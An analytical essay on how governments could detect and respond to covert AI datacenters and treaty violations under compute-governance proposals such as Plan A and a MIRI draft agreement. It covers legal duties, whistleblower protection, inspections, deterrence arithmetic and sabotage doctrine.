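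The Illinois filing is the nearest thing to a licence, because from 2027 a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing. The filing must list the company's owners, its Illinois offices and three contacts, but not its datacenters or chips. Under the version of the bill considered before final passage, a company that didn't file would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about the price of twelve H100s. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

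A covert project could avoid most of these duties without breaking the law. Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training. A company that stayed below 10^26 would have no duties. A company that exceeded it would be exempt from the framework, audit and filing requirements if it had little revenue, unless it was affiliated with a larger company.

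*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes a rule the federal government proposed in January 2024, which would have made American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The reports would have included customers' names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. The proposal was based partly on an executive order that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. An American regulator who wanted a chip ledger today would therefore need new legal authority, or at least a new rule.

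### Prosecutions and the guidance of May 2026

Smugglers already face up to 20 years in prison under the federal export statute for a wilful violation. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. According to prosecutors, members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. At 2025 prices, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, less than 1 percent of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by then. The case against Supermicro employees is more than 15 times as large but was slow to reach an indictment.

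Both cases involve American companies, whose bank records and staff American investigators can reach. They suggest that the government can build a good case against a commercial smuggling network, given time. They are weaker evidence that it can find a datacenter, because prosecutors had to show that the chips left the country illegally, not where they ended up.

The Commerce Department has also had trouble making its rules clear. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in Malaysia. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement into a broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce that rule's new requirements, and exporters began to ask whether the 2023 requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the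 Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that this confusion may have let American firms sell an unknown number of chips to Chinese subsidiaries for over a year. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports a claim that Chinese companies obtained hundreds of thousands of chips this way. If that is right, the unclear rule may have let through a number comparable to the total smuggled. The Bureau maintains that the requirement never lapsed, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that an exporter wilfully broke the law when the exporter could point to a year of official silence.

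The guidance also allows genuine datacenter operators to keep using and servicing the chips they have until further notice. FDD wants the government to start withdrawing access to unlawfully bought chips, and criticizes the guidance for giving chipmakers no new duty to check where their orders go. Letting operators keep the chips seems defensible, since some probably bought them in good faith. But the Bureau could have required operators to declare the chips in return, which would have given it a small register of the hardware it had lost track of.

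### Whether chip rules require mass surveillance

Many critics of Plan A have argued that nobody could track every AI chip without a surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, responds by comparing the chips to controlled medicines. Despite registration and inspections, a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people never notice the rules. He admits that the paperwork burdens doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages. He roughly estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulations are. The estimate is mostly guesswork, and a chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th percentile.

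The comparison works well for approved datacenters, which, like pharmacies, are few, known and used to inspections. It is less informative about the search for covert ones. Alexander notes that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches, and the hunt for hidden chips could have similar effects if it extended to small quantities. It wouldn't have to at present, because a suspect would need about $500,000 worth of hardware to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e, and the police would mostly be visiting warehouses.

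That could change as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a government would have to lower the limit from 16 H100e to about 0.6 within three years to keep the same protection. A few good gaming cards have that much compute, so the police would then be interested in people's homes. This seems to be the best version of the surveillance objection. The MIRI draft tries to avoid the problem by restricting research, which is itself a serious limit on freedom.

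Plan A's rules for consumer hardware are milder. If production were on course to double, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, governments could cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI. Alexander counts the resulting price rise as a real drawback, along with Plan A's ban on training new models with downloadable weights after 2030.

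#### Searches under the US Constitution

Lu argues in a Harvard law journal that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, would allow a government to collect some kinds of data from cloud companies but probably not others. Courts have generally held that people lose constitutional privacy protection for records they give a business for its ordinary purposes, such as the phone numbers they dial. Billing records, hours of chip use and the size of a training run would probably be unprotected for the same reason. Encrypted training data and models would probably still be protected, because the customer took deliberate steps to keep them private. No court has settled how these rules apply to cloud computing.

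A government can't avoid the problem by making the cloud company do the searching. If a law forces a company to inspect its customers' files, a court may treat the company as a government agent. Several appeals courts have accepted scans for images of child abuse, but the companies had chosen to run them for their own reasons. Also, if software flags a file and no employee looks at it, an official who opens it may learn more than the company knew. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that the official needed a warrant to do this, and two have allowed it without one.

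The First Amendment also limits what a government can force companies to disclose. Courts usually accept requirements to report plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run. Lu expects it to be legally harder to make a company judge whether a model could be dangerous, and harder still to make it write software that breaks its own encryption. Apple raised this kind of First Amendment objection in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got in another way and the courts never decided the question.

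On this reasoning, an American chip ledger and a limit based on FLOP would probably both survive a challenge. Recomputing samples of traffic would be riskier if it exposed customers' conversations, which is another reason to develop zero-knowledge proofs. A cap on capabilities research could also be vulnerable, because companies would have to classify projects that don't fit neatly into any category. Lu recommends asking for objective measurements and using technology that reveals only whether a customer complied, but acknowledges that the data easiest to collect lawfully may be of little use in judging how dangerous a model is.

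Inspectors might not need a warrant for each visit to an approved site. American courts allow warrantless inspections of a few closely regulated businesses, such as firearms dealers, although the Supreme Court refused in 2015 to add hotels to the list. For covert sites, the legality of a thermal survey depends heavily on which buildings it covers. The Court held in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) that police who point a thermal camera at a home are conducting a search. Lu notes that the decision rested mainly on the special protection of the home, so a survey of industrial buildings would probably be lawful, but one that included houses would be much more doubtful.

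### Protecting the people who report

These limits make insiders more valuable, because employees can tell the police things the police couldn't lawfully find out themselves. But current law protects only some of the people who might notice a covert datacenter. In Illinois, the act's own protections apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An electrician who wires an undeclared hall probably isn't one of them and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

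Laws against retaliation also help only if the employer can't hide its motive, so it is safer if the employer never learns who reported. Confidential channels keep the report secret, but they can't conceal the audit that follows. If only three people knew about a problem and an auditor arrives a week after one of them complained, the company has a good idea whom to suspect. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) works out how an auditor could limit what a company learns this way.

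In the model, an auditor receives reports about several organizations and repeatedly chooses one to audit. Each organization sees every choice and knows the auditor's method. The auditor promises that adding or removing any single report changes the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. Suppose δ = 0.1 and a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular employee filed a report. After seeing the audits, the company could guess correctly whether the employee did so at most 55 percent of the time.

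An obvious method is to audit a random organization with probability p and otherwise pick the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that this barely works. With C organizations, the promise requires

p ≥ 1 − δC / (C − 1)

For ten organizations and δ = 0.1, at least 89 percent of the choices have to be random. The auditor would then pick the organization with the most reports at most 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. This limit would be the same even if that organization had 500 reports and the others had none, because the method adds the same amount of randomness however strong the evidence is.

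Their better method adds random noise to the number of reports and then audits the organization with the highest noisy count. The noise hides the effect of any single report, but an organization with a large lead is still likely to be audited. By their formulas, an auditor who planned 100 audits of these ten organizations, again with δ = 0.1, would need noise with a standard deviation of about 6 reports at the start, rising to at most 10. An organization 30 reports ahead of all the others would escape the first audit less than 0.4 percent of the time. In simulations, the method performed almost as well as an auditor who simply followed the reports.

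The guarantee has limits. It weakens with each report a person files, so three reports from one employee would raise δ from 0.1 to 0.3. It also depends on a trustworthy auditor, and Richter and Kusner had no real auditing data to test the method on. The most serious limit is that an auditor can't reliably act on one report if it can change the chance of an audit by only 10 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a large AI company, where many employees could notice the same problem. But a covert datacenter might produce a single tip in its lifetime, and no enforcer would want to leave the response to chance. To act on that tip and still protect its source, investigators would have to find other evidence, such as power records, that could have led them to the site without it.

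### A government that hides its own project

All of this assumes that the government wants to find the datacenter. If the government runs it, the regulator, the police and the prosecutors all work for the operator. The Illinois act would help little, because it defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that built a model for the military could use that exclusion to argue that some of the act's duties didn't apply.

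Legislators control the budget, which should give them some chance of noticing a large project. A new site for 500,000 H100e would cost about $23 billion at today's efficiency, more than a fifth of what the United States spends on intelligence in a year. But during the Second World War, Congress voted about $2 billion for the atomic bomb, and only a few members knew what the money was for. In 1943 the Secretary of War asked Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into military waste, to stop asking about the bomb factories, and he did. Today the Defense Department can still limit reports on its most sensitive programmes to a few senior members of Congress. A project that borrowed chips from a friendly company's approved datacenters might not appear in the budget.

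Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from the inside, are another possibility. They often have the necessary security clearances, but a president can try to remove them, and Donald Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. A compute plan would be safer if some inspectors answered to the legislature and had a legal right to see the whole ledger, including the entries for military chips. These inspectors could see how many military chips there were while the chips' locations stayed classified.

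Chip factories would provide another check. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so an American agency that wanted an unrecorded delivery would need help from people outside its control. China could more easily get unrecorded chips from its own factories. Plan A's shared shut-off is also useful because it gives some control to an outsider. A government wouldn't halt its own secret project, but the other government could if the chips were in an approved datacenter and the software worked as intended.

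Treaty partners have the strongest motive to look for violations, and under Plan A their auditors would work inside approved datacenters. They would find it much harder to check a site the government hadn't declared, especially if the government could veto a challenge inspection. If the project were also hidden from the legislature, an official who objected to it or a member of Congress who asked about the money might still expose it. If the legislature knew about the project and approved, domestic inspectors would have little reason to expose it. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence, or on an insider willing to break the secrecy laws.

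## Responding to another state's violation

A government that suspects another state of cheating can ask questions and request a visit, but it can't get a search warrant there. If the answers don't satisfy it, it can impose penalties. These have to be severe enough to deter cheating, but governments also have to avoid starting a war over an error such as a software bug.

### From the alarm to a judgment

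Scher and colleagues set out a full procedure in the MIRI draft and borrow much of it from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the United States suspected China, it would go as follows:

1. The United States notifies China, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the United States asks the Council for help. The Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions with experts.
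3. The Council can order a challenge inspection. China must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Both governments have to approve the inspectors.
4. The Council decides whether China broke the agreement. If it did, the Council can require more monitoring, make China give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

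Even if the Council decided immediately, the first visit could come six days after the first notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too slow for AI. In six days, an approved site with 100,000 H100s could complete half of a 10^26 FLOP run, and the covert project in Plan A's scenario could complete two such runs and start a third.

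The delay does less harm if the suspected chips are off. Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body can't tell whether chips at a declared site are being used within the rules, the operator has to switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This would prevent a dishonest operator from finishing a training run during the dispute, though an honest operator would lose money while inspectors investigated. No equivalent rule can protect against a covert site, because inspectors don't know which chips need to be switched off.

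### Evidence that both sides can check

If inspectors recompute a sample at an approved Chinese datacenter and the result doesn't match the record, both governments can repeat the calculation on their own machines. If China blames a faulty chip, the inspectors can test that chip. They can also recheck the computations that ran before and after the suspect one.

Re-examining flagged sites makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose 20 of 1,000 approved sites are cheating, and a monitor flags 95 percent of the cheating sites and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 19 cheating sites and 49 honest ones, so only 28 percent of the flagged sites would be cheating. If a second, independent check caught 95 percent of the flagged cheating sites and cleared 99 percent of the flagged honest ones, about 97 percent of the sites that failed both checks would be cheating.

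A suspicion about a covert site may never get past the first stage, because the evidence might be an intercepted message that an intelligence agency can't show anyone without revealing how it got the message. The MIRI draft creates a division of the technical body to receive such intelligence and keep it confidential, but it also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this requirement would send American intelligence about a Chinese site straight to China. An agency that noticed this would probably submit very little.

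The dispute that ended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how long an argument over secret evidence can last. American officials first told Moscow in 2013 that they suspected a Russian cruise missile violated the treaty, and they accused Russia publicly in 2014. They didn't publicly name the missile until 2017 or explain how Russia had tested it until 2018. Russia denied the violation throughout, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

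Shareable evidence doesn't guarantee an inspection either. In 1993, the IAEA showed its board American satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and within weeks it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A demand to inspect a suspected covert site can therefore lead a state to withdraw from the agreement.

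The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, unless the Council agrees to more. If a search of electricity records produced 300 false leads in one country, inspectors would need 15 years to visit them all. Governments would have to save their requests for the strongest cases, and some of those would depend on evidence they didn't want to share.

### When cheating doesn't pay

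As with fines on companies, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed the expected gain. But a court can punish a company once prosecutors have proved their case, whereas other governments have to believe the evidence against a state and then decide to act on it. If *p* is the chance of detection, *a* the chance that other governments act on it, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain, cheating doesn't pay when

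p × a × L > G

The table applies this to a violation worth $20 billion to the cheating state. All the figures are invented.

| | Approved site | Covert site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of detection | 95% | 40% |
| Chance that others act on it | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of paying the penalty | 76% | 20% |
| Penalty needed to deter | Over $26 billion | Over $100 billion |

Losing a few large datacenters might be a large enough penalty to deter a violation at the approved site, but the penalty for a violation at the covert site has to be five times the gain. Governments may hesitate to impose something that severe on evidence they can't publish. A larger threat can therefore be less credible, which lowers *a* and cancels some of the threat's effect.

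False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a state that obeys the rules may still pay the penalty. If an honest state has a 5 percent chance of being punished, cheating at the approved site raises its risk from 5 to 76 percent, and the necessary penalty grows only slightly, to $28 billion. Cheating at the covert site raises the risk from 5 to only 20 percent, so the penalty has to exceed $133 billion. If an honest state also had a 20 percent chance of being punished, no penalty would deter cheating at the covert site, because cheating would not increase the state's risk.

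Frequent false alarms also make governments slower to act on real ones. Suppose false alarms from software bugs cut the chance of a response at the approved site from 80 percent to 20 percent. Even if monitors still caught 95 percent of violations there, a cheat would face a 19 percent chance of being penalized, about the same as at the covert site. Investigating every alarm properly is expensive, but it reduces both wrongful punishments and ignored warnings.

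The calculation also assumes that the penalty arrives in time and that the state cares about it. A leader who expected superintelligence to bring military dominance within months might accept almost any sanction, while one who expected it to kill everyone would see no gain in building it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the second belief, since they call the incentive to race illusory.

Penalties would hardly matter if algorithms became so efficient that both governments could run superintelligences in secret. Each government would then have to refrain from running one because it feared its own system, knowing that the other might go ahead. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A points out that a government would have to be much more convinced of the danger to do this than to sign the deal.

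### Penalties that don't need an address

Governments have proposed or used several kinds of response, and some of them can work even if nobody knows where the covert site is.

| Response | Effect on a site nobody has found | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspended benefits | Its owner pays a price, but the chips keep running | Open withdrawal |
| Chip sanctions | Worn-out chips become harder to replace | Slow results; other countries may not join |
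| Matched expansion | The project falls further behind | A new race |
| Sabotage or strikes | Usually none | War, or an attack on the wrong building |
| Destruction of approved chips | Its owner pays a price, but the hidden chips become relatively more important | Destruction on a false alarm |

Members of the MIRI agreement would be able to buy AI chips from one another and keep using them under supervision. Non-members would normally get no chips, and members could also stop them from renting computing power or using AI models online. The Council could take some of these benefits away from a member that cheated. If China had 17.5 million H100e in approved datacenters and 500,000 hidden, it would risk 35 H100e of approved computing power for every one it hid.

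Suspending benefits would be less effective against China because the approved chips would mostly be on Chinese soil. Without a working remote shut-off, other governments couldn't stop China from using them. If they pushed too hard, China could expel the inspectors and run all the chips it had. Suspending benefits is therefore most useful against smaller states that import all their chips and couldn't realistically carry on alone.

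Sanctions on chips and chipmaking equipment work more slowly, but they affect a covert project directly because its hardware wears out. They are weaker against China, which makes its own chips but still depends on some foreign equipment. The sanctions also need support from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Friedman expects these countries to bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and a share of the profits before they join any global deal (*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*).

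Matched expansion means the other side speeds up its own lawful development until the covert project can't catch up. Plan A nearly does this from the start. This response requires neither the location of the covert site nor proof of a violation. But a government that expanded because of a mistaken suspicion would have loosened the limits for nothing, and its rival would probably expand too. Matched expansion also makes no sense under a halt such as the one in the MIRI draft.

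### Sabotage and strikes

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states avoid attacking each other because they would be destroyed in return. In this theory, if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on datacenters. Expecting this should deter every state from trying. Supporters think the threat already exists without any treaty, since datacenters are large and hard to defend.

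The MIRI draft agreement includes a similar threat. A member could attack a project that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not its host state had joined. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and renounce any attempt to take territory or change the regime. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave such threats unstated. They prefer to state them because a clear threat deters better and clear limits make the threat harder to misuse.

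The member could attack without the Council's permission, although the Council would review the attack afterwards. Oddly, the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory but not an airstrike on it. The other members also promise in advance not to treat a justified attack as provocation or grounds for reprisal. That promise seems very hard to rely on if the state under attack has nuclear weapons.

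An attack on approved datacenters might not delay a country for long. If its stock of chips doubles every year, it gains as many chips over the next year as it already has. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of the stock and deliveries continued, they would replace the loss in about 11 months. The attacker could extend the delay by attacking chip factories too, but for most American chips that would mean attacking Taiwan. The delay would last longer under the MIRI draft, which lets the Council cap chip production so that no state can build up quickly after leaving the agreement.

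A strike would do more lasting damage to a covert site, because its owner would have to replace the chips in secret, but the attacker would have to find the site first. For a cyberattack, the attacker might not need the exact address but would still need a way into the site's systems. The Stuxnet virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, reached Iranian centrifuges that weren't connected to the internet. But its designers knew in detail what equipment Iran was using, and an agency that had never located a datacenter probably wouldn't know that much about it.

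Intelligence about a site can also be wrong. In August 1998, the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because officials believed it was linked to nerve gas. Part of the evidence was a soil sample, and many experts later doubted the link. A government that bombed a warehouse because it suspected a covert datacenter might likewise never be able to show that one had been there.

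Strikes on known sites can also push a programme into hiding. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA inspection. Iraq then put much more effort into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later. A state that lost an approved datacenter to a strike would have a similar reason to hide the next one.

*To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls the MAIM theory unrealistic and argues that the AI race makes a first strike more tempting. It recommends making important systems harder to destroy, which is almost the opposite of what Plan A does.

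### Chips as hostages

The AI Futures Project wants the two governments to deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which each keeps some of its chips where the other can reach them. Friedman gives the example of Chinese datacenters in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If China expelled the inspectors from its datacenters in Canada, the United States could seize or destroy them before China got much use out of them, and China could do the same in Mongolia.

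Threatening to destroy approved chips directly addresses open withdrawal. Those chips are the main thing a state would gain by leaving, and the threatened attack would destroy many of them. Everyone knows where they are, so the threat doesn't depend on secret intelligence. It should also be more credible than a threat to bomb Beijing or Washington, since the targets are machines outside either country.

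The same threat could backfire against a covert project. If a crisis destroyed 99 percent of the world's 200 million approved H100e, about 2 million would survive, and a hidden stock of 500,000 would go from 0.25 percent of the world's compute to 20 percent. With 1.5 million hidden, Plan A's median estimate, the share would be over 40 percent. A state with secret chips would therefore have less to fear from mutual destruction than an honest one, and might even want to provoke it.

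Governments could reduce this problem by threatening smaller losses. If they had good evidence of 500,000 hidden chips, they could demand that the state shut down a million approved ones, and destroy those chips themselves if it refused. The state would lose two chips for each one it hid, while the rest of the lawful industry stayed far ahead of the covert project. The governments would still have to agree on an estimate of how many chips were hidden, and the state could retaliate against their chips. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* lists finding more ways to deter covert projects as a subject for further work.

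Friedman objects that vulnerable datacenters can make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some missiles, such as those on submarines, would survive a first attack and could be used to retaliate. Chips in Mongolia would not survive an attack, so if the United States thought China was about to destroy them, it might try to use or move them first, or destroy China's chips before losing its own. Canada and Mongolia might also object to hosting such targets.

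*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, adds that a dangerous AI project might appear only as a disagreement among experts, unlike a missile launch, which both sides can see on radar. A government could also threaten to destroy the chips for unrelated reasons. If China's economy relied less on AI than America's, China might gain an advantage if both sides lost their datacenters. An unstable leader could also trigger the destruction for no good reason.

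These objections seem strong enough to rule out an all-or-nothing threat, but they apply less to smaller threats. A temporary shutdown of one datacenter is easy to reverse if the alarm was false. Governments would also be more willing to order it, so a state that cheated would have more reason to expect it.

### Whether leaders would act

Even accurate detection of a violation can fail to prompt a response if the people who receive the results prefer not to believe them. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a nuclear test. A White House panel concluded that it probably wasn't one and suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite. Many intelligence analysts disagreed, and suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa. A confirmed test would have forced President Carter to make a difficult choice about how to respond.

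Under a compute plan, leaders would have similar reasons to explain away an alarm. A president who had staked a re-election campaign on the deal would rather attribute the alarm to an accounting error than to a violation. A regulator who depended on AI companies for expertise might accept their explanation too easily. More sensors wouldn't remove either motive, although clearer evidence would make the excuses harder to defend in public.

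Friedman makes a broader version of this objection. Monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but it can't give either state a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. China might understand the dangers of superintelligence and still prefer weaker AI under its own control. The United States might refuse to share the research that would make the deal attractive to China. The two sides would also need trust, because they would still have to agree on the original chip declarations, the standards of evidence and who settles disputes.

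According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be a little over 6 percent a year. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, report that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new datacenter.

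The critique of Plan A points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before they become crises. In the scenario, the American and Chinese leaders argue over a promising but risky training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. The critique raises the question of whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve smaller disputes.

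In a reply, the AI Futures Project says its members debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. It argues that even a loose arrangement, with open research and a mutual threat to destroy compute, would be safer than the current race. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the concern that governments wouldn't sign such an arrangement.

Governments could make inaction harder by agreeing on consequences in advance. The MIRI draft's switch-off rule partly does this, because inspectors don't have to wait for a president to decide that a violation has occurred. The World Trade Organization, which the critique cites as an example for settling disputes, goes further by adopting a panel's ruling automatically unless all members agree to reject it, so the losing country can't block the ruling alone. A compute plan could similarly suspend any datacenter that failed two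 independent checks until both governments agreed to reopen it.

Even that kind of rule needs continuing support. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear cases. A losing country can now leave a dispute unresolved by filing an appeal that no one can hear. A state that disliked a compute plan's rulings could look for a similar way to stall them.

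Automatic penalties are also much better suited to approved sites than to covert ones. Both governments can inspect a failed computation at an approved site, but if secret intelligence were enough to trigger a penalty, either government could punish the other just by accusing it. For covert sites, a safer automatic rule might withdraw some benefits from a state that refuses a challenge inspection. The refusal would be public, so nobody would have to reveal an intelligence source. A falsely accused state could avoid the penalty by accepting the inspection.

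This would work only if neither government could veto inspections on its own territory, so the MIRI draft would need to change. Friedman would start with less ambitious commitments, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian datacenters and export-control relief that governments can withdraw. The MIRI draft also allows for a gradual start, with transparency and confidence-building measures before the full agreement. These steps wouldn't stop a determined covert project, but they would show whether the two governments respond to small violations before either has to rely on the other to respond to a large one.
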